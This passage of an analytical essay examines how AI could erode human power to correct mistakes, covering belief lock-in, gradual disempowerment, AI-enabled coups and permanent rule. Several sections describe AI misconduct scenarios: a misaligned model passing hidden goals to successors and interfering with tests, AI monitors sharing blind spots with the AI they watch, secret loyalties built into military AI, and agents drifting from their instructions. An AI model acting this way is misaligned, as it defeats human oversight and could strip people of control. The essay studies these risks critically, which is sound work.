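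Society does not need everyone to keep every skill, though. A few thousand people who could still read scans unaided could teach the rest, provided hospitals could wait for the training. Averages don't show whether such a group exists. Park and colleagues report that their equations, which treat everyone as identical, predict much greater losses than their simulation, in which some people delegate little and remain highly skilled. Whether a profession can recover may depend on whether it keeps enough of these people, even if the average member has lost most of the skill.

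### How a belief could become locked in

People also need skill to judge whether an AI's answer is right. If they lose it, or stop checking, they end up taking more of their beliefs from the AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could entrench a mistake. AI models learn from what people write and prefer, people adopt some of the models' views, and newer models then learn from those people. A person may hear their own opinion repeated by an AI and take it for independent confirmation.

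Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity, such as the safe dose of a drug. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. The people report their estimates and confidence to the AI. The AI combines these reports and sends back its own estimate, which the people combine with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own evidence, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it.

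Nobody allows for the fact that the reports contain recycled information. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value. If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually.

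With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 50 trips through the AI an early measurement counts about 14,000 times as much as a new one. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and recycled confidence fades.

Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition because modest trust is enough to meet it, but that depends on how much weight the AI gives each person in a large group. If it averages their reports, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight when a group is larger.

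The false value a group settles on can still be close to the true one. The group's final estimate is roughly an average of its early measurements, and if people's errors are independent, they mostly cancel out. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the final error is typically about 3% of the error in a single measurement. The greater danger is that the group stops learning. If the right dose changed, for example because the disease became resistant to the drug, people would hardly notice the new evidence.

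### A simulation and a year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. They used a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with differing opinions on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back. On all four topics they ran, opinions that started out varied ended up close together and near one extreme.

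This simulation illustrates how the process could work, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave. The 100 simulated people were copies of one model, told how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topic. Real people have friends and memories, and they sometimes strongly want to disagree.

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

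Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares pairs of concepts. For each pair, they find the smallest branch that contains both and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. If the average result is R and the tree contains T concepts, then

diversity = 1 − log R / log T.

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If pairs typically meet only at the trunk, R is 1 and diversity is 1. If they typically meet in a branch of 1,000 concepts, R is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

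The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, as Qiu and colleagues expected if newer versions feed users' own ideas back to them. But for one date, the result depended on how they measured diversity. When they followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed toward a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

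Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract more questions about certain tasks because it is better at them. The versions also came out only months apart, which left little time for a new version to learn from people the previous one had influenced. Above all, the data record what people discussed with a chatbot, and people can ask about fewer topics without changing their beliefs. The study is a reason to look for the feedback loop, but it is far from showing that beliefs have become locked in.

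### Other sources, and a way out

People can also ask a colleague, read a book or try a rival system. The mathematical model leaves this out, since its people never talk to one another and consult only one AI. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rising diversity among GPT-3.5 users may reflect people finding more uses for AI. They also mention that AI can gain some abilities without learning from human opinion, and that people check facts. Experiments and surveys have produced conflicting results on a similar fear about social media, that recommendation systems trap people among opinions like their own.

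Consulting more sources protects people from error only if the sources are independent. Ten AI systems that learned from the same texts, and from one another's output, could all repeat the same error. A colleague who got the answer from a chatbot provides no independent check either, and people often cannot tell where an opinion came from.

Although Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, a belief in their model can recover if people come to trust the AI less. If both weights stay at 0.11 for 50 trips through the AI and then fall to 0.09, the excess confidence fades within about 45 more trips, and new evidence affects the belief again. Trust has to fall only just below the level at which the excess confidence began to build, so there is no hysteresis. But people who feel certain and find that everyone agrees with them have little reason to lower their trust.

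This way out also requires that everyone has kept making their own measurements. The Turkish pupils who copied wrong answers from GPT-4 had stopped working out answers themselves. If most people did the same for years, a scandal that destroyed their trust in AI would not by itself give them better beliefs. They would first have to collect new evidence, and they could do that quickly only if some people had kept the skills to investigate without AI.

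## How institutions could lose the power to correct mistakes

Even people who keep their skills and think for themselves can correct a society's mistakes only if its institutions respond to them. Governments and companies respond partly because of elections and laws, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, obey the law and serve in the army. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could gradually remove this need until people permanently lost their influence, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned the outcome.

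### How each loss could lead to others

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between the influence people exert on institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the influence they have without trying, because institutions need them to function. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its citizens, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

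In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People spend what they earn from working, so companies produce what people want. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers and companies would have less reason to serve them. A company that kept people in charge of decisions AI could make faster would lose business to its competitors. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

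States could also come to need people less. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons might not. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might be unable to challenge a decision without asking another AI to explain it.

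Cultural movements have always needed people to spread their ideas, so a movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them. But AI systems could keep producing and spreading harmful ideas whatever happened to the people who believed them.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose automation puts most of a country's workers out of work, and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. The workers have enough to live on, but they can no longer strike, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If it later restricts elections, they have little to bargain with. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

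Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome that might not look like a catastrophe, in which people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of economic and political power shrinks. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

### A trend without a known threshold

In regime-shift terms, the state is how much influence people have over their institutions, and the driver is the capability and cost of AI compared with human workers. The feedback arises because institutions that need people less also respond to them less, so these institutions become freer to adopt policies that reduce their need for people further.

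This describes a trend but does not show that a threshold exists. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions researchers still have to answer. Much depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose automation directly takes away 5 points of people's influence on a scale of 100, and every lost point leads to the loss of another half point. The losses of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on add up to 10. If every lost point instead leads to the loss of another 0.9, the total is 50. If it leads to the loss of at least one more point, the losses continue until almost no influence is left. Nobody has measured the strength of this feedback for any society.

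People could lose influence for a very long time even without a threshold or hysteresis. If influence simply declined as AI improved, it would stay low for as long as AI stayed capable, and AI capability is unlikely to fall, partly because nobody can recall models that developers have published. People could then regain influence only by weakening its link to AI capability, for example with laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues support such laws but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a law prevents, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

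There are also reasons to doubt that institutions abandon people they do not need. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Established laws and habits can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But neither example is a full test, because Norway still needs teachers and soldiers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

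### When a small elite gains the power

Kulveit and colleagues worry that power could pass to systems that no person controls. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more concerned about the people who own the AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he explores a "tail risk", an extreme outcome that may be unlikely, and makes his case without a formal model.

The process starts when governments exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data laws to help them keep up with foreign rivals. State support lets these companies borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers and chip makers. Their customers have dismissed staff and reorganised around AI, so they cannot easily refuse a price rise. Governments lose the income tax that workers used to pay and have to negotiate with the AI companies over how to replace it. Carvalho calls this growing concentration an "AI black hole". The companies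 could threaten a whole country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a national strike cuts off labour.

Carvalho also argues that European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared unrest and needed workers. Capable robots would weaken both motives. A family that owns a car factory today needs employees and customers, and it pays taxes on what it sells. With advanced enough technology, the family could use the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. It would then need far fewer workers and customers, and the government would have few transactions to tax.

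The black hole can form only if the leading companies keep a lasting advantage. In January 2025, Carvalho thought the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, made this less likely, and the later publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is further evidence against a lasting advantage. But mutual dependence could end without a monopoly, since a thousand competing companies could all stop needing workers. Competition policy, which Carvalho considers a critical remedy, would so address only part of the problem. Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lottery, which would give ordinary people seats that money could not easily buy.

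As in Greaves's dictatorship, the people able to change course would benefit from leaving things as they are.

### A model that puts a date on irreversibility

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate when institutions would irreversibly lose the power to correct mistakes. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower but more serious dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems designed to capture attention would make it worse. Emergencies would use up the money and experts needed for prevention, and officials would hand more decisions to AI because it was faster. Eventually officials would be unable to judge the AI's recommendations.

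The main equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − αUₜ).

Cₜ is the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change AI recommendations in year t. Dₜ is delegation, the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Uₜ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8%, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9%. A second equation,

Dₜ = f(Sₜ, 1/Cₜ),

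makes delegation rise when AI amplifies alarming events more strongly, which is Sₜ, and when human capacity falls.

Sahoo reports that the capacity to correct mistakes drops below the point of no return after 18 years, plus or minus three. Giving people formal ways to contest AI decisions delays this to about 25 years, and protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention delays it to about 38.

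These dates depend heavily on the assumed rates. If institutions delegate everything and never use their own judgement, capacity shrinks by δ + α, or 17%, each year. It then falls to a tenth of its starting level after ln(0.1)/ln(1 − δ − α) years. The table compares this simple calculation with Sahoo's results for three pairs of rates.

| Yearly loss from delegation and from disuse | Years until a tenth of capacity remains | Sahoo's time to irreversibility |
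|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 45 | 40–50 years |
| 8% and 9% | 12 | 15–20 years |
| 15% and 15% | 6 | 8–12 years |

The equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise, whatever the rates. Sahoo's finding that every pair of rates leads to irreversibility therefore does not show that the conclusion is robust. The equation also does not support Sahoo's claim that the system has two stable outcomes. High capacity is not a stable state, because an institution that lost a little capacity would never regain it.

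Suppose the equation included retraining, with institutions training enough people each year to restore 5% of the capacity they lack. Even with full delegation and constant disuse, capacity would then settle at about 23% instead of falling to zero, and it would climb again if delegation stopped. Sahoo argues that there would be little retraining because it would compete for money with urgent crises and with AI that already works. That may be true, but the equation assumes the result instead of deriving it.

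The evidence for the rates is also poor. Sahoo supports the 9% partly by citing *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that skills fade by 10–20% a month.

To test the theory against history, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because $150 billion is only around 5% of the roughly $2.7 trillion the government spent in 2007. A real fall in prevention spending would fit the theory, but it could also reflect a change in political priorities that a later government could reverse. We therefore can't use the 18-year figure to estimate how long institutions have.

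### AI companies as an early case

AI companies have gone further than most institutions in handing their own work to AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, track three things that the companies can hand over:

- **Work.** Anthropic's AI, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code that the company adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.
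- **Review.** AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches a dedicated human safety review.
- **Decisions.** People still set the overall direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model.

The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to mean that decisions about safety and deployment are increasingly passing to AI. The rise shows that people give less detailed direction, but it is weaker evidence that they have given up the final decision.

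As AI speeds up the rest of a project, human review takes up a larger share of the time, so companies face more pressure to drop it. Suppose a project takes ten days of programming and five days of human review. Dropping the review would save a third of the time. If AI cuts the programming to one day, the project takes six days, and dropping the review would save five of them. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

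Pistillo and colleagues fear that a model with goals its developers did not intend could help train its successor, pass on those goals and interfere with the tests meant to detect them, and that the successor could then do the same to the next model. They report that AI companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

People can read only a tiny share of the records and still be in control, since auditors also rely on samples. But auditors choose their own samples, and here AI chooses most of the records that people read. If the AI monitors have the same blind spot as the AI they watch, the reviewers may never see the problem. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of how well its human reviewers catch errors.

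The companies can still stop their research, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but a pause gives little evidence of whether the staff could do the work without AI.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes two theories of gradual decline, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, for leaving out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In Jedlička's view, both include feedbacks that speed up the decline but none that slow it, so they describe a society that slides into catastrophe with almost no opposition.

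Workers have resisted technology that threatened their jobs before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance as AI spreads, because many of the people it displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organise.

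People also react to forecasts, so voters who believe AI is about to take over might stop it from doing so. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", after the "technological singularity", a hypothesized point at which AI progress transforms the world. People would cause a social singularity because they think the technological one is near, and they could do so before it arrives.

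Countries would then respond differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's ruling party tightly controls the technology and public debate. One country might restrict AI after unrest while its neighbour adopted it faster. Divisions would also open within countries. People whose jobs depend on AI companies, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might defend the technology against people who had lost their work to it.

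This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline. In the earlier example, influence collapses if every lost point leads to the loss of another 1.1. If resistance prevented a fifth of those further losses, the figure would drop to 0.88, and an initial loss of 5 points would level off at a total of about 42. People would still have more than half of their influence and could use it to recover the rest.

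Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI weakens people's ability to resist. A strike works when an employer needs the strikers. Studios could not replace their screenwriters in 2023, but they might not need them once AI writes equally good scripts. The machine breakers did not stop industrialisation, even though the new factories still needed workers. A government with advanced AI might also detect and break up protests before they grew. A country that restrained AI could fall behind others that did not.

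People may also react too late. In a 2023 survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job.

These replies are strongest for a society that has already automated most of its work and its security forces. Employers and armies still need people, so a backlash now would have real power. The dispute is largely about whether people would act before they lost that power, and neither side offers a way to estimate how likely that is.

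Branching paths are not necessarily safer. Jedlička accepts that some could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. A political defeat could then suddenly end people's power to correct course, after years in which that power had seemed secure. But differences between countries would make a worldwide loss of this power less likely. A country that kept its institutions could later help others rebuild theirs, as the Allies did after the Second World War.

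### The November 2026 dispute

Leaders of the largest AI companies have argued over how much authority to hand to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

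Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a specific task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also supported slowing or stopping some uses, for example to limit job losses. He accused rival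 executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), while Axios stood by its report.

The quarrel gives some support to Jedlička, because people were already fighting over superintelligence before anyone had released it. The quarrel also reached electoral politics. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

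The executives disagreed less on the central question than their language suggested. All of them publicly rejected government by AI, and all of their companies sell AI that does a growing share of human work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about that growing share. If they are right, people could lose control through thousands of separate decisions to automate a task, each of which might seem sensible to all of these executives.

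It is easy to tell whether an AI is governing or just completing a task when it drives a car, but much harder to tell when it drafts a law, decides who qualifies for a benefit or advises a minister during a crisis.

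## Rule that AI could make permanent

The political scientist Milan Svolik established how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16, according to *The political economy of ending tyranny*. Rulers have had most to fear from the officers and officials they depend on. If AI did their work and never turned against the ruler, that danger would disappear.

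In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep a government and its aims stable for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that this would be feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

A regime that holds all the power can still lose it. Finnveden and colleagues describe three steps that could make its rule permanent: preserving its goal exactly, staffing itself with AI that shares the goal, and preventing anything from disrupting it.

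### Preserving the goal

A written constitution leaves open questions its founders never considered, and nobody can ask the founders once they are dead. A regime with advanced AI could train a system on its founders' views until it answered as they would, then store the system and consult it centuries later. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the regime could store the founders' own minds.

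The regime can protect the stored system from decay by keeping several copies. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of changing by accident each year, and the regime compares the copies annually and restores whatever value most of them have. With three copies, the majority value of a given digit will be wrong about once in 3,400 years, with five about once in 100,000 years, and with 11 about once in 2 billion years. Real storage is far more reliable than this, and better methods of error correction need less duplication. The errors must be independent, so the regime would keep its copies far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

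### Staff that share the goal

Exact storage is useless if the AI systems that run the government no longer have the original goal. They would have to keep learning to cope with new situations, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The regime could frequently reset its systems to a tested version, and use systems that had learned little to supervise those that had learned a lot. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and follow the majority. If its AI systems reliably abandoned the original goal after encountering a particular argument, the regime could ban that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

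Researchers have not yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a permanent regime would need to solve only an easier version. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a regime without rivals could use slow, inefficient methods to check it. But before the regime became dominant, it would still be racing for power and would have to rely on AI it had tested in a hurry.

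Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the other two. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every way goals might drift.

### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes a regime that already has no military or economic rival. AI would do all its essential work, so a general strike would achieve nothing. The regime could also assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses, which is nearly $88,000 a year per person watched. In the past, computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. If the price fell tenfold per decade, the annual cost would be under $900 after 20 years.

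The regime might not need such close surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space to found a competing civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a world with one central power than in a divided one.

Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. By one estimate, they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation each century, which would give a civilisation a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A government run by AI should do better, since it would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcano blocked out the sun.

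### What has changed governments in the past

A world government would have no foreign countries to defeat it in war or weaken it by example. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

AI could also help end ageing, or replace rulers with systems that do not age. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. The researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees, and calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

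Records of dictators who died in office support Sandberg. In *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Ageing may matter more in future. The average dictator is now about 65, up from 55 in 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup. A regime that survives its ruler's death can still change a great deal. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died, but his successors abandoned much of his economic policy.

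New technology has changed which values spread. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would end once people had invented everything important. They might stop threatening a dominant regime much sooner, because few inventions could make a powerless group stronger than a government with an almost unlimited supply of loyal AI.

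Rebellion has been the most common danger to dictators, but its form is changing. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that coups had fallen to less than 10% of dictators' exits by 2012, while the share of dictators removed by revolts had risen from 4% to 12% since the Cold War. Loyal AI officials would protect a ruler from coups, but the ruler would also need loyal AI soldiers or police to survive a mass revolt. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a regime might not need to suppress revolts, because most of its subjects could be AI systems that it had designed to approve of it.

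### A deeper basin of attraction

In regime-shift terms, loyal staff and surveillance would deepen the regime's basin of attraction, so the regime would recover faster from disturbances and it would take a larger one to dislodge it. Disturbances would also be smaller once wars, successions and disruptive inventions had ended.

The equation dx/dt = m + kx − x³ shows how powerful this combination is. When m is zero and k is positive, the stable states are at √k and −√k, and small disturbances fade at a rate of 2k. Now suppose that random shocks constantly push the system around, with a variance of s per unit of time. If the shocks are small, the average time before they push it out of its basin is approximately

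(4.4/k) × exp(k²/2s).

| Strength of feedback (k) | Size of shocks (s) | Recovery rate | Average time before leaving the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 660 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 98,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Halving s makes the system last about 150 times as long, and doubling k makes it last over a million times as long. AI might therefore make a regime last far longer without removing every source of instability. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured k or s for a government. The formula also leaves out rare, very large shocks such as a world war, which could end a regime much sooner.

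Ecologists look for slower recovery from small disturbances as a sign that a stable state is weakening. As a dictatorship became more entrenched, recovery would speed up. Protests would end sooner each time and the regime would replace disloyal officials within days, so an outsider who looked only at recovery times might think the society was unusually healthy.

### How permanent rule could begin

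*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to the leader personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys, and those systems might pass it on to the AI they help to build. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building government AI to obey the law, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

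Some of the groundwork for permanent rule doesn't require very capable AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help governments repress people or avoid accountability, and finds that the systems have similar features under democratic and authoritarian governments. Many of them aren't advanced or especially accurate.

AI systems could also take power for themselves. Anyone who staged a coup with AI would have to trust it to hand over power afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues think that if designers fail to solve the alignment problem, misaligned AI is more likely to end up ruling the world than people are to carry on as before. They do not ask whether such a regime would keep its goals stable, but that might make little difference to humans, because AI rulers could quarrel and change their aims for thousands of years without ever returning power to people.

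Permanent rule might even begin with a treaty. MacAskill describes countries that build an AI to enforce an agreement and design all their military and police systems to obey it. They could have a good reason, such as preventing a war, but they would need a reliable way to inspect each other's AI. If the treaty contained a serious mistake, correcting it could be as hard as removing a dictator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because the government would have no other states to compete with.

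A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last, the regime would be more than a million years old after 17 periods.

To last, the regime would need its risk of collapse to fall from one period to the next, as well as each period's length to double. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, its chance of surviving all 17 would be only 17%, compared with 81% if the risk started at 10% and halved every time. The early periods are therefore the most dangerous for the regime and the best time for others to act. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes safeguards for that stage, including laws that automatically end the emergency use of AI after a crisis and independent boards that can revoke permission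 for it.

### Would it really last?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he accepts that technology could remove most sources of change but doubts that it would end competition. Even if a government completely controlled its own society, another government could still attack it.

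He also gives reasons why competition might stop. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead. Rival powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might be much easier to defend than to attack. But MacAskill acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were all temporary. If competition continued, Karnofsky thinks the result could still be bleak and predictable, with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings taking over most of the galaxy.

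In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson points out that immortality does not guarantee stable values. Cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change, and software can last forever but tends to stop working properly. Hanson also doubts that any one power could take over the world, unless a single AI suddenly became far more capable than everything else. Even then, he expects that AI to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

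Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a regime's rule, but people might live under it for a billion years first. The precautions they describe also answer part of Hanson's argument about values, because the regime could restore its founders and ask them to inspect its current officials, which no city can do. They address his doubts about a takeover less fully because the last step of their argument assumes that the regime is already dominant.

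Experiments have begun to test whether AI keeps its goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every system tested drifted further from its instructions in long tasks under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each had to invest a fund for maximum profit while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. All of them kept pursuing profit for 30 rounds.

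The researchers then had these models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several copied its mistake, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. This supports resetting AI frequently, since a fresh copy has no bad example to follow. But a fresh copy that had to judge a dispute in a changed world would need to learn that world's history, which might mislead it. Thirty rounds with models from 2025 are also very weak evidence about what AI could do over a million years.

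Permanent rule may become likely over a long enough period even if each attempt would probably fail, because only one has to succeed. If the chance were 1% per century, it would be about 63% over 10,000 years. People might lower the chance by building institutions to prevent such attempts, but those institutions would themselves have to be very stable.

### Making good institutions last

The same methods could protect human rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through an approved process, such as voting or moral reflection. A society governed this way could last a very long time and remain recoverable, because its people could still correct its course.

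In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says he would prefer open-minded values to win if lock-in is inevitable, but would rather remove the risk of lock-in. Elsewhere he acknowledges a "lock-in paradox": people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity spends centuries debating what is good before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that MacAskill overlooks the danger that a central power strong enough to protect such a debate could also end it.

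People have often been sure of things their descendants found appalling, which is a reason to keep options open even when we feel sure. Some people would still reject that aim because they are sure that liberal democracy is right and may think it reckless to leave future generations free to choose fascism.

MacAskill compares consulting a stored AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The constitution they helped create protected slavery, although it allowed amendments. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states permitted slavery, more than enough to block an amendment against it. The country abolished slavery only after a civil war. An AI that had kept the peace and enforced the constitution as written could have let those states keep slavery for as long as they liked.

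## Slowing recovery as a warning sign in ecosystems

Protecting a stable state is often easier than restoring one, so people have good reason to look for signs that the state is weakening. The state itself may change very little as it weakens. In the fold equation, dx/dt = m + x − x³, raising the driver m from 0 to 0.35 takes the system nine-tenths of the way to its threshold, but x moves only from −1 to −0.71. The system's speed of recovery from small disturbances changes much more.

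For about 20 years, ecologists have tried to turn slowing recovery into an early warning signal, a statistic that shows when a stable state is weakening. These signals work well in models and some careful experiments, but they are much less reliable in the kind of records ecologists usually have.

### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Suppose a disturbance moves the system a small distance y from its stable state, x₀. If we put x = x₀ + y into the fold equation and drop the terms in y² and y³, which are tiny, we get

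dy/dt = −(3x₀² − 1)y.

The disturbance fades exponentially at a return rate of 3x₀² − 1. When m is 0, the rate is 2, and half of a small disturbance fades in 0.35 units of time. When m is 0.35, the rate is about 0.53, and the same recovery takes 1.3 units. The rate reaches zero at the threshold. Ecologists call this decline in the return rate critical slowing down. It happens because nothing pushes the system in either direction at the border of its basin of attraction, so the push back toward the stable state weakens as the border moves closer to that state.

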